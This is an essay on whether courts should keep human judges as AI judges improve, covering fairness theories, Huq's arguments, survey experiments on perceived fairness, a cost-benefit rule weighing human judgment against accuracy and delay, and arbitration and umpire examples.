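A judge who owns her house outright and has a secure salary and a pension will never plausibly face eviction. If role-reversibility requires a realistic chance of trading places, she can't hear a tenant's eviction case, and hardly any judge could hear a burglary case. If it requires only that the same law applies to her, she qualifies, but it is hard to see what the tenant gains. A more appealing reading is that the judge must have the same kinds of things to lose, such as a home or time with her children, even if she is unlikely to lose them the way the defendant might. This reading also allows a judge to sentence a fifteen-year-old, even though she will never be fifteen again.

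The argument is harder to apply to foreign litigants. An American citizen who decides asylum claims can't become an asylum seeker in her own court, because the United States doesn't deport its citizens. The refugee in front of her has no vote and no part in American self-rule. So either the refugee loses nothing when an AI decides the claim, or the value of a human judge comes from something humans share whatever their citizenship, such as being able to fear for their lives. The second answer is much more attractive, but it no longer bases the argument on democracy, so a prisoner in a dictatorship would have the same reason to want a human judge.

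No judge can become a company, so role-reversibility gives two insurers arguing over a shipping contract little reason to object to an AI judge. Their shareholders and staff may lose money, but so do bystanders in most commercial cases. This limit seems like a merit of the argument, since it leaves a large part of the courts' work open to AI. But it produces an odd result when a company evicts a tenant, because the tenant could insist on a human judge and the company couldn't.

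Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's central example is the criminal jury. Jurors come from the general population and return to it after deciding one case. Any of them could become a defendant, and the defendant could have been called to serve on someone else's jury. A professional judge and a tenant can't trade places in the same way, because the judge could fall behind with the rent, but the tenant can't become a judge without legal training and an appointment. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think the ability to trade places explains some of the jury's core features and is among the best reasons to keep it, though they don't claim that it is why juries first arose, at least not in any strong sense.

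Real juries only partly fit the ideal. American federal law, for instance, keeps many people with felony convictions off juries, although they know from experience what it is like to be a defendant.

The jury example also shows that the argument is an awkward defence of existing courts. A country that took role-reversibility seriously might have twelve local residents decide evictions, perhaps with an AI to explain the law, rather than a professional judge. Yet most countries leave most cases to professionals, and few litigants complain that this makes them less than equal. A defender can say that a jury satisfies the condition fully, a professional judge satisfies it well enough, and an AI doesn't satisfy it at all. That is coherent, but "well enough" then means little more than that the judge lives under the same law as the litigants, which seems too weak a reason to accept many mistaken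 evictions.

### What a hearing is for

Older theories of fair procedure focus on what the litigant gets to do. They often explain why a hearing matters even when it does not change the outcome, so they seem to offer the relation that role-reversibility was meant to capture.

Jerry Mashaw, an American scholar of administrative law, based procedural rights partly on dignity. In a passage Huq quotes in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he wrote of a "need to explain and justify our actions", and said that losing the chance to do so "denies our self-worth". The tenant may want to tell the court why she spent the rent on heaters even if she knows it won't save her home.

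Two other legal philosophers, Lon Fuller and Jeremy Waldron, tie the same idea to law itself. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) quotes both. For Fuller, a court differs from other ways of settling things because the affected person takes part by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments. For Waldron, legal procedure treats people with respect, "as though they had a view or perspective of their own" on how a rule applies to them.

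Lawrence Solum instead asks why anyone should obey a judgment she believes is wrong. Every court makes mistakes, so some losing parties are right to think they should have won. Solum answers that a person who had notice of the case and a fair chance to take part has a reason to accept even a mistaken result as legitimate. He argues that this right to participate can't be explained solely by its effects on accuracy or cost.

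Suppose an AI judge holds a proper hearing. It asks the tenant about her messages to the landlord, lets her explain the heaters, changes its provisional view when she produces a receipt, and answers her questions about the ruling. She has taken part, and what she said could have changed the result, so Solum's requirement seems to be met. His argument still applies as AI improves, because even if a system is wrong in only three cases per hundred, the losing parties in those cases are still owed something. But the argument only supports holding a hearing and doesn't require a human to conduct it.

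Mashaw's concern is harder to satisfy. People normally explain themselves *to* somebody, and a tenant who had told her story to a tape recorder wouldn't think she had been heard. Whether an AI judge is more like a listener or a tape recorder depends on whether it can treat her explanation as a reason. Fuller's view depends on this too, and Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia point out that if machines can't respond to reasons, automated adjudication is a contradiction in terms on his account.

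Whether it is disrespectful to give someone an AI judge depends partly on what other people get. It is hard to see an insult if everyone, from tenants to ministers, goes before the same AI judge. But if companies get human judges and poor tenants get an AI, the tenants could reasonably conclude that the state thinks less of them, even if the AI is the better judge.

The philosopher R. A. Duff has a more demanding theory, though it covers only criminal trials. He argues that a trial not only establishes what happened but also calls the defendant to answer a charge of wrongdoing and, if the court finds it proved, to answer for the wrong. This explains why courts won't try someone who is too ill to understand the proceedings, even when the evidence is overwhelming. Such a trial might well reach the right verdict, but the defendant couldn't answer the charge.

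Duff holds that defendants answer to their fellow citizens. Not just anyone can demand such an answer, just as a stranger on a train can't demand to know why you missed your sister's wedding. An AI system isn't a fellow citizen, so it seems to have no standing of its own to call anyone to account. Perhaps citizens could speak through it, as a legislature speaks through a printed statute. But legislators decide what a statute says before it is printed, whereas no citizen would have listened to the defendant's answer before the AI condemned her.

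So Duff's theory gives a reason for a human to hear the defence and stand behind a criminal verdict. It gives very little reason for a human to judge the tenant's case, since nobody accuses her of a crime. It also fits few criminal cases, because most convictions in the United States follow a guilty plea rather than a trial.

### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

If being judged by a human has value, the law might give everyone a right to it. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, comes close by giving people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In the United States, Wisconsin's Supreme Court held in 2016 that a risk score may not be the deciding factor in determining whether an offender can safely live under supervision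 in the community.

Huq examines four possible justifications for such a right in general and rejects them all. He has in mind decisions that the state makes in large numbers and with plenty of past data, such as those on welfare and bail.

Accuracy is the easiest of the three grounds for Huq to dismiss. Under American law, people have a right to a system with an acceptable rate of error, not to a correct decision, and machines usually make fewer errors than humans on predictive tasks. Huq does worry about tools whose errors fall mostly on one race, but he treats this as a separate problem of equality because human decisions can spread errors just as unfairly and contain more of them.

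The second justification concerns the person affected by the decision, who may want to take part for its own sake or to give reasons that could change the result. Huq finds few places where the law already protects participation for its own sake. A criminal defendant has a right to choose a lawyer, but the lawyer then does most of the talking, which suggests that the law protects the choice of a representative. Defendants may also represent themselves, but only within strict formal limits.

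Huq also doubts that humans show more respect than machines. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, a powerful stranger may go through your failings in public, rank you in a few minutes and take a dislike to you. A machine could spare people that. He mentions Woebot, a therapy chatbot whose users found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. Given these points, he thinks the argument from dignity may leave little more than an "aesthetic preference" for dealing with a human, which our children may not share. Some people may instead hope that a human will show mercy, but nobody has a right to mercy.

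The case for letting people give reasons is more troubling because of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost federal housing assistance when an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. Most readers will conclude that everyone in her position should have access to such a person.

Huq thinks the story misleads. A human who can override the machine will correct some errors and introduce others, as most of the bail judges did. People whose claims the machine rightly rejected, whom Huq calls Elizabeth Taylors, will also appeal, and an official can't easily tell them from the Catherines. When the Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled. If a system lacks a relevant fact, Huq would add that fact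 for everyone instead of letting individuals appeal.

His third group of justifications concerns how the state decides. One complaint is that machines act without reasons. Huq answers that the state often does too, for instance when the Supreme Court declines to hear a case, and that designers put reasons into a system when they choose its goals and data. Another complaint is that machines treat people as members of a group. Huq looks for what is right in this complaint using an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out of the room, believes it is blue now, and a friend who walks past sees that it is. Both beliefs are reasonable, but only the friend's would have been different if the screen had been red.

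Statistics like the owner's are fine for forecasting but worse for deciding what someone did, because people have no reason to behave well if the evidence against them would be the same however they behaved. Huq adds that deterrence is the state's concern and so can't be the basis of an individual's right.

He seems to conclude this too quickly. If a court disbelieved the tenant because nine in ten tenants in arrears invent their heating problems, she would have a complaint of her own, since nothing she did could have affected the finding. But her complaint would be about the evidence, since a human judge could rely on the same statistic and an AI judge could do without it by reading her messages to the landlord.

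Finally, Huq considers harms to society. Human decisions slow the state down, which could be valuable if the alternative is a fleet of drones that kill automatically. They may also guard against blind trust in machines, keep the law flexible and limit the power of whoever owns the data. Huq takes these concerns seriously but doubts that an individual right to a human decision addresses them. People who decide separately whether to demand a human are a poor check on a government or a large company. Regular audits, or breaking up concentrations of power, would be more direct.

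Huq tentatively suggests a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one. He means that the system shouldn't rely on flawed training data, should meet the usual standards of its industry, and should respect due process, privacy and equality. This is broader than the statistical meaning, in which a forecast is well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the people given a 30% risk of offending go on to offend. He leaves the details for later work.

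### What survives Huq's objections

Huq argues against a general right, and he tests each justification largely by itself. A narrower right, for people who face prison or the loss of their home, could rest on several justifications together. He also leaves much of the courts' work to humans, because in 2020 he saw no prospect of machines handling ethical questions. That reason depends on what machines can do, so the capability premise challenges it. If AI becomes good at such questions, his reasons for rejecting a right in welfare offices could also apply in courtrooms.

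T. R. S. Allan, a legal theorist whom Huq cites, holds that the law has a moral claim on citizens' allegiance because they take part in it as responsible equals. Huq doesn't find this view compelling, but he concedes in a footnote that he may have no complete response to it. Of the views Huq lists, Allan's comes closest to role-reversibility, and examples of what the law now permits can't refute it. But Allan's claim, like Solum's, is about the citizen's participation, and showing that the judge must be human would take a further argument.

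The remark about an aesthetic preference is also weaker than it seems, because many of the things people owe one another depend on custom. A family may want people to carry the coffin at a funeral even though a motorised trolley would be steadier, and an undertaker who ignored that wish would wrong the family. A reason based on custom may disappear if the custom changes, but it is still a reason until then.

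A humiliating five-minute hearing shows that the court is short of time, not what being heard by a human is worth. Huq could fairly answer that a right to a human decision would in practice produce many such hearings, so anyone who defends the right also has to ask for the time and money for longer ones.

The right Huq proposes instead would be hard to use in practice. Catherine Taylor could not tell whether the system that rejected her was well calibrated. To use this right, she would need the system's error rates, or at least a chance to rerun her case with corrected facts. A complaint like hers can also reveal a fault that affects thousands of others. Huq accepts that individual reviews may be useful for diagnosis, which is a reason to keep some of them.

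Another reply is that AI judging can make a procedure seem less fair to people. *Bias in adjudication and the promise of AI* raises this objection to the argument that courts should replace human judges because they are biased and inscrutable, and connects it with the right to a fair trial in the European Convention on Human Rights. The claim is partly empirical, and researchers have tested it.

### How fair people find AI judges

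Chen and colleagues ran two experiments with samples chosen to represent the American population. In September 2020, 1,710 people each read a story about John Smith, a 25-year-old who loses in every version. He fails to get a $2,500 refund for a camera, is refused bail on a marijuana charge, or receives the maximum sentence for manslaughter after a bank teller dies of a heart attack while he is robbing the bank.

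The stories varied in whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John got a hearing, and whether anyone could understand how the decision was made. In the algorithm's hearings, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words and assessed his credibility and emotions. Understandable decisions were made by following a flowchart that anyone could retrace. Participants then rated the procedure's fairness from 1 to 7. A second experiment, in March 2021, used only the bail story and recruited 5,086 people.

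| Change to the story | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Hearing instead of no hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Understandable decision instead of an opaque one | +0.31 | +0.30 |

People found the algorithm less fair by about half a point. The gap was not clearly larger for a prison sentence than for a camera, since the differences in the gap between stories were small enough that they could be due to chance. The type of case affected ratings more than the type of judge did. The algorithm's sentencing scored about 4.4 on average, while the human arbitrator's refund decision scored about 3.6.

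In the second experiment, participants rated an algorithm that offered a hearing and an understandable decision about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting" and conclude that human judges have no irreducible advantage in perceived fairness.

That conclusion is a little too favorable to the algorithm, because a hearing raised the human's score too. The gap between human and algorithm was about 0.52 points without a hearing and 0.65 with one, and the difference between those gaps could again be due to chance. People still preferred the human when both offered the same procedure. An AI court can offset that preference only if it gives people something the human court doesn't. It could easily do so, since an AI judge could give everyone an hour and many human judges can't.

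Chen and colleagues also tried to explain the gap by asking participants how accurate and thorough the decision-maker was, whether it understood John's perspective and whether John would feel he had a chance to voice his arguments. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29.3% of the gap, thoroughness for 27.3%, understanding for 12.0% and voice for 2.0%. This pattern is surprising if you expected people to care mainly about being heard by a human. However, the estimates rest on strong assumptions that nobody can check, for instance that no hidden attitude affects both a person's beliefs about accuracy and their rating of fairness.

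More recent work looks at assisted judging. NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, a research seminar announcement, describes an early version of the design. Participants judged a court run by an algorithm, by a human, or by a human with an algorithm's help, and the human's review was either thorough or brief. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) report the published results from two experiments with 7,651 participants in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*. The hybrid procedure closed the gap even when the human barely looked at the case. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals.

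*AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) also found that people rated AI judges as significantly less fair than human judges, both in their procedure and in how they treated people, but rated hybrid decisions much like human ones. *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach) found that giving reasons makes public decisions seem fairer, which fits the earlier result about understandable decisions.

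### What a preference can prove

These results are limited evidence that human judgment has non-instrumental value, even though the people who have to live with the decisions seem to want it for its own sake. Over half of the measured gap in the bail experiment came from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness, which concern how well the judge does the job. The stories described the algorithm as highly accurate, but many participants evidently didn't believe it. If they did, much of their preference for a human judge might disappear.

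Even a preference that survived might have nothing to do with the relation between judge and judged. Some people may simply find AI judges unfamiliar, or worry about software bugs. Preferences can also be bad guides to value. Huq describes how, in 2018, Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective tool for finding defective water pipes because residents objected, and went back to having people decide where to look, which turned up far fewer. If a survey showed that defendants thought judges of their own race were fairer, few people would conclude that justice requires matching judges to defendants by race.

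The hybrid results are especially hard for defenders of the relation to explain. If what matters is that a fellow human hears you and decides, a human who glances at the algorithm's recommendation and signs it shouldn't be good enough, but for most participants it was. They may be responding to a human's name on the order more than to anything the human does. In the 2026 article, Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token human oversight makes a flawed automated process look legitimate.

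These results don't show that being judged by a fellow human has no value. Participants rated a stranger's case in a short story, and someone about to lose her own home might notice things they didn't. Survey results also don't determine whether Duff is right about what a criminal trial is.

Perceived fairness also bears on Lord Sumption's instrumental point about acceptance. Some research suggests that people who think a procedure was fair are more likely to obey the result, although Huq notes that other researchers have challenged this.

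In a better experiment, participants would first watch a human judge and an AI judge decide a few hundred cases with known answers, until they accepted that the AI was at least as accurate and thorough. They would then be given a dispute of their own over real money, with the same hearing and the same written reasons from either judge, and asked how much they would pay to have the human. If they would pay nothing, being judged by a fellow human probably matters less to people than its defenders think. If they would pay a lot, researchers would still need to find out why.

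## How much accuracy human judgment is worth

Researchers might run that experiment and find that people would, for good reasons, give up a lot of accuracy to have a human judge. A more accurate AI wouldn't make those reasons wrong, but keeping human judges would then mean giving up more accuracy.

Let *v* be the value of having a human decide a case, *c* the harm that a wrong decision does, *h* and *m* the error rates of human and AI judges, and *d* whatever extra the human costs, including delay. On average, a human judge does *c* × *h* of harm per case and an AI judge does *c* × *m*. So a court should keep the human judge if

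*v* ≥ *c*(*h* − *m*) + *d*.

### The price of a human decision

Suppose for now that *d* is zero, and that human judges get 8% of evictions wrong and AI judges 3%. In 100,000 evictions, keeping human judges means 8,000 wrong decisions instead of 3,000. That is one extra error for every 20 cases, so keeping them is justified only if having a human decide a case is worth at least a twentieth of the harm of an error. If a wrong decision does $10,000 of harm, a human judge has to be worth at least $500 per case to the tenant, the landlord and anyone else who cares who decides.

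| Human error rate | AI error rate | Extra wrong decisions in 100,000 | Smallest *v* that justifies a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 7% | 1,000 | *c*/100 |
| 8% | 3% | 5,000 | *c*/20 |
| 8% | 0% | 8,000 | *c*/12.5 |
| 20% | 3% | 17,000 | about *c*/6 |

The loss from a human judge's extra errors can't exceed *c* × *h*, even if the AI is perfect. In this example, an AI with a 3% error rate already brings the loss to five-eighths of that maximum. Anyone who would accept a loss of 8% of *c* to keep a human judge would still do so however accurate AI becomes. The bottom row shows that bad human judges can increase the loss more than good AI does. A court that wants to keep human judges can therefore reduce the loss by giving them more time for each case.

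Higher stakes raise both the harm of a mistake, *c*, and the value of human judgment, *v*. If both double, the choice between a human and the AI stays the same. A prison sentence calls for a human judge more than a parking fine does only if *v* grows faster than *c*. That is plausible if a criminal trial calls someone to answer to fellow citizens, as Duff argues. In a dispute between two insurers, *v* may be close to zero, so a small advantage in accuracy would justify using the AI.

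A single error rate also doesn't show which errors a judge makes. Suppose that wrongly evicting a tenant is ten times as bad as wrongly refusing to evict one. Suppose also that the human judges' 8% error rate consists of 2% wrongful evictions and 6% wrongful refusals, while the AI's 3% consists entirely of wrongful evictions. If a wrongful refusal counts as 1 unit of harm, the humans do 26 units of harm per hundred cases and the AI does 30. The humans would then be the better choice even if nobody cared about having a human judge.

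When a question has no right answer, as with whether the tenant gets six weeks or eight, *h* − *m* has no clear meaning. The rule then reduces to *v* ≥ *d*, and a modest preference for a human judge can be enough to satisfy it.

Nobody knows *v*, and for most legal questions nobody knows *h* or *m* either, so a court can't simply calculate the answer. The rule is more useful for finding out what people are committed to. Someone who would keep human judges when the accuracy gap is 5 percentage points, but not when it is 20, is committed to a *v* between a twentieth and a fifth of *c*.

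### Refusing to weigh

Some people will think it is a mistake to weigh human judgment against accuracy at all. Democracies give every adult a vote without asking whether a better-informed electorate would choose better governments. Perhaps the state owes people a human judge in the same way, however many errors that causes.

American procedure gives this view little support. According to Hasday, American law treats accuracy as the paramount goal and generally gives it up only when a slight gain would cost too much. Scholars disagree about whether a litigant's right to participate can also justify giving it up. An absolute right to a human judge also becomes hard to defend when AI judges are much more accurate. If human judges got 40% of evictions wrong and AI judges 1%, the right would lead to 39,000 more wrong decisions in every 100,000 cases, and the people who lost because of those errors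 have rights too.

A more moderate option is to let human judges keep the job as long as they meet a minimum standard, such as getting at least 90% of cases right, however good the AI becomes. This fits Huq's observation that American law guarantees people an acceptable rate of error, not a correct decision. It also improves on the claim that the median judge is good enough, because it specifies a level of accuracy and gives a reason for tolerating the shortfall.

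The approaches can disagree. The table assumes that *v* is 6% of *c* and *d* is zero.

| Human error rate | AI error rate | Weighing | Human unless wrong in over 10% of cases | Absolute right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 3% | Human | Human | Human |
| 8% | 1% | AI | Human | Human |
| 12% | 9% | Human | AI | Human |
| 15% | 3% | AI | AI | Human |

The third row is a problem for the minimum standard, which removes the human judges even though the AI is only slightly better. And whoever sets the limit at 10% instead of 5% must have some idea of what human judgment is worth, so they still weigh it against accuracy, but only once and in advance. That may be an advantage, because a court with a fixed limit wouldn't have to reconsider its judges every time a company released a new model.

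### Letting the parties choose

If the parties chose their own judge, nobody would have to estimate *v* for them, but the parties may disagree. If the tenant wants a human and the landlord wants the AI, one of them has to accept a judge they didn't choose, along with that judge's error rate.

Arbitration avoids this problem, at least in theory, because both sides agree to have a private decision-maker settle their dispute. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a large non-profit provider, opened an "AI Arbitrator" to two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. According to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the parties check the AI's understanding of their submissions, and a human arbitrator then reviews the outcome, revises it if necessary and issues the award.

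The Association claims cost savings of 35–45%. But Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the AI Arbitrator hadn't produced any awards by March 2026, partly because both parties had to agree to use it. The Association's chief executive, Bridget McCormack, had spoken of a flood of requests in a newspaper report reproduced in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026). Both could be true if one side often wants the AI and the other refuses. A builder waiting for payment wants a quick ruling, but the customer who owes the money may not. So the slow start is weak evidence of how much people value a human judge, especially since a human issues the award anyway.

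Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), in *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, promote Arbitrus, a service that automates the whole arbitration process, from a company that Gandall and McLaren run. They say it costs a flat $10,000, compared with $100,000 for ordinary arbitration, and claim that it already performs as well as human arbitrators. In a test on 100 hypothetical disputes, they found no hallucinations and only two ungrounded sources. That is a good record on citations, but a ruling can cite real cases and still favor the wrong party.

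Gandall and colleagues expect automated arbitration to take over much of what public courts do as more work and shopping move to private platforms. Consent also means least in those settings. If every landlord in town puts an AI arbitration clause in the lease, a tenant agrees to it only because she needs somewhere to live. Her choice would be better evidence of what she values if she made it after the dispute arose, with a human available at about the same price and speed.

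If parties can authorise an AI judge by consenting to one, then agreeing to a human judge should rule out an AI. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes a 2026 case in which a Quebec court used similar reasoning. An arbitrator had dismissed a claim for about 1.2 million Canadian dollars, relying on legal authorities that didn't exist. The court held that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to a decision by that person. It found that he had in effect delegated the decision to AI, and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator. Using AI to help draft the award wouldn't have been enough to overturn it if he had checked his sources.

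An American litigant, LaPaglia, made a similar argument against the games company Valve, claiming that an agreement to use "a neutral arbitrator" gave the arbitrator no authority to rely on AI for his ruling (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). His evidence included ChatGPT's assessment that a passage in the award read like AI writing. A federal court dismissed the case in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, so the question is still open, as is whether American courts would enforce an award made by a machine alone if both parties had agreed to it. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, said in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) that the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 basically requires courts to enforce such agreements on their own terms, but that an award no human has signed off on is questionable.

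California's legislature took the opposite approach with SB 574, a bill that prohibits arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI. The committee's July 2026 summary lists no exception for parties who agree to such delegation. The American Arbitration Association opposed the bill, and the Daily Journal expected an earlier version to make the AI Arbitrator "virtually unusable". Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* reports that the ban was still in the bill shortly before enactment. According to Law360's *Newsom Signs New AI Worker Protections, Atty Limits*, the governor then signed a group of AI laws. SB 574 is probably among them, since they include limits on the use of AI in legal practice.

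A ban of this kind treats a human decision as something people can't give up even if they want to. That makes sense for the tenant with the clause in her lease, but much less sense for two construction companies that have lawyers and would be risking only their own money.

### A right to an AI decision

Lobel (2024) takes the opposite position to California's, arguing in *Automation Rights* that people should have a right to demand AI, and institutions a duty to use it, wherever it outperforms humans. Lawmakers now tend to require a human more firmly as the stakes rise, even though errors do the most harm there. Aviation rules do the reverse, letting planes fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying.

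Lobel wants lawmakers to compare humans and machines on performance, access, opacity, how easily people can trace failures, prospects for improvement, and liability. That is better than listing AI's faults, but it leaves out *v*. The omission seems fine for lorries, since nobody has a claim to share the motorway with human drivers. In court, though, the dispute is about whether people have a claim to a human judge.

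The disagreement is clearest over an experimental finding, cited by Lobel, that patients will accept worse health care to have a human decide. Lobel counts this as irrational distrust of machines, which the law should help people overcome. A defender of human judges could read the same finding as people giving up better care for something they value. As in the fairness experiments, the right reading depends on whether the patients believed that the AI was better.

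Even so, the 5,000 litigants in the example have a serious argument for a right to automation. If a tenant loses her home because a human judge missed a defect that the AI would have caught, she can say that she never asked for a human. But if she had a right to the AI, the law would need a rule for cases where her landlord claims a right to a human. One possible rule is to let the party with more to lose choose. In most evictions, that would be the tenant.

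### Umpires

Arguments about AI judges usually get mixed up with doubts about their accuracy. In baseball, though, even opponents of the radar system concede that it is more accurate than human umpires, and some of them still wanted to keep the umpires.

Hasday collects people's reasons for keeping human umpires. One columnist thought that baseball was better off living with missed calls than changing in ways nobody could foresee. Another would miss the entertainment of arguments over calls. Some wanted to preserve "framing", the catcher's art of moving the glove so that a ball looks like a strike. Others liked having umpires who could call more strikes when a game was lopsided or a storm was coming.

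Hasday isn't persuaded, because a league that wants borderline pitches to count as strikes 60% of the time can program that, and it has no reason to reward catchers for fooling umpires. He takes more seriously the worries that a league couldn't openly program a bigger strike zone for lopsided games, even if everyone privately wanted one, and that a single programming mistake would affect every game. But he thinks these worries would justify human umpires only for pitches without a clear answer. He concludes that baseball doesn't support any reasonable objection that isn't about accuracy.

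That goes a little too far. A fan who enjoys watching a manager shout at an umpire loses something, even if it isn't worth many wrong calls. Baseball is also a poor guide to what people value in courts. A batter doesn't explain himself to the umpire, and nobody holds him accountable for a wrong. Even if *v* is close to zero in baseball, it could be large in a courtroom.

Baseball is better evidence about acceptance. Arguments nearly stopped after the minor leagues brought in the machine, which counts against Lord Sumption's prediction that people will be less willing to accept an adverse decision from a machine. But players trust a device that is precise to a fraction of an inch, and a tenant has no comparable way to check a ruling about her boiler.

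Hasday gives a condition for when everyone could agree that a machine is more accurate. Of every 100 decisions, let *A* be the number with a clear answer and *B* the number without one, and let *C* and *D* be the human and machine error rates on the clear ones. Even if the machine does worse on every unclear decision, it comes out ahead if

*A* × (*C* − *D*) > *B*.

If 95 pitches in 100 are clear, and humans get 8% of those wrong while the machine gets none wrong, the left side is 7.6 and the right side is 5. But if only 80 evictions in 100 have a clear answer, the same error rates make the left side 6.4 and the right side 20. People who disagree about how to decide the unclear cases could then also disagree about which judge is more accurate, so courts would have to argue about *h* − *m* as well as *v*.

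For the 2026 season, Major League Baseball adopted a compromise in which a human umpire calls each pitch and the machine settles any call a player challenges. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when it fails, so players have a reason to save them for calls they are sure are wrong.

Hasday suggests a similar system for courts, in which a human judge would decide first and the loser could appeal to an AI judge. If the AI agreed with the human, the loser would have to pay the other side's legal fees or face some other penalty. Suppose that half of the 8,000 people who wrongly lose would appeal, that the AI corrects nearly all of those decisions, and that few other losers appeal. The error rate then falls from 8% to about 4%, one percentage point above the AI's own, and the loss from having a human decide falls from a twentieth of *c* to about a hundredth.

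That is an impressive saving, though it depends on tenants being willing to risk paying the landlord's legal fees. It also creates a new complaint, because a tenant who persuaded a human judge could lose her home on appeal to a machine she never chose or spoke to.

### A human signature

Courts could try to avoid any loss of accuracy by letting the AI decide and having a human sign the decision. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) distinguishes between a human's real and apparent influence over a decision, which such an arrangement conflates.

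| | A human has real influence | No human has real influence |
|---|---|---|
| **A human seems to be involved** | Manifest humanity | Skeuomorphic humanity |
| **No human seems to be involved** | Faux automation | Full automation |

A design is "skeuomorphic" if it imitates an older thing, as the shutter sound on a phone's camera does. Real influence means meaningful discretion over the particular case, so designing the software doesn't count. European guidelines on automated decisions similarly require oversight to be more than a "token gesture" and the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result.

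A judge who signs forty AI drafts a day without reading them belongs in the top right corner. The court's error rate is then the AI's, and *d* includes the judge's salary. In return the tenant gets somebody to answer for the order, but nobody has listened to her or weighed her reasons. She also has less chance to contest the decision than in an openly automated court, because she won't think to challenge the software if she believes a judge weighed her story. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues argue that a false appearance of human control deprives people of a real chance to contest a decision, and makes it harder for the public to debate whether it wants such decisions automated at all.

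Unfortunately, the signature may satisfy people. In the fairness experiments, a human who barely looked at the case was enough for most participants, so a court short of money has a strong reason to offer only that. The law already protects appearances by requiring judges to withdraw from cases in which they merely seem biased. But judges must also be impartial, so this rule doesn't show that the appearance of human judgment is enough.

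Litigants often can't tell which corner of the table they are in. The Los Angeles County Superior Court is testing an AI clerk for judges, built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. An earlier version of SB 574 would have required California judges to disclose when they or their staff relied on generative AI for a ruling. Legislators agreed to instead require the state's Judicial Council to revisit its rules on judges' use of AI every two years. The AI Arbitrator's name suggests a machine, but the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* says the product doesn't replace the human arbitrator. If so, it has the opposite problem of looking more automated than it is.

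Having a human judge decide only part of a case isn't automatically a good compromise either. If a judge who really decides half of the issues provides half of the value and half of the extra errors, the ratio of value to errors stays the same. The court improves that ratio if it gives humans the parts of the job where they matter most and add the fewest errors. In the tenant's case, an AI could check the notice and add up the arrears, and a human judge could hear her out and choose the date.

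### Years of waiting

So far *d* has been zero, but in many courts it may be the largest part of what is lost by keeping human judges. India's courts have more than 50 million pending cases. If human judges were 5 percentage points less accurate than AI judges, they would decide 2.5 million more of those cases wrongly. The wait for a decision also does harm.

Take a tenant who is suing to get her boiler repaired. Let a wrong decision count as 100 units of harm and each cold year of waiting as 5, and suppose that a human judge would reach her case three years later than an AI judge would. Then *d* is 15. Even if the two judges were equally accurate, a human decision would have to be worth 15 units to justify the wait, three times the price in the first example. The AI could even be the worse judge. If it got 15% of such cases wrong and the human 8%, the price would be

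100 × (0.08 − 0.15) + 15 = 8,

so someone who valued a human decision at 5 units should still choose the AI. (A tenant who is resisting eviction may see it differently, since each year of delay is another year in her home.)

In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala, a state in southern India, barred judges in its district courts from using AI tools to reach findings or decide cases. Such a ban protects whatever value human judgment has, but it makes people wait longer for their cases to be decided. Software that schedules hearings or transcribes testimony can shorten the wait without taking any decision away from a judge, so a court that insists on human judges has more reason to use it.

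If people can leave the queue by choosing an AI judge, a tenant who takes an AI ruling this month over a human one in three years isn't showing how little she values a human judge. She may choose the AI only because her home is cold. If the government could cut the wait from three years to three months by hiring more judges, the fair figure for *d* would be the cost of those judges plus three months of waiting.
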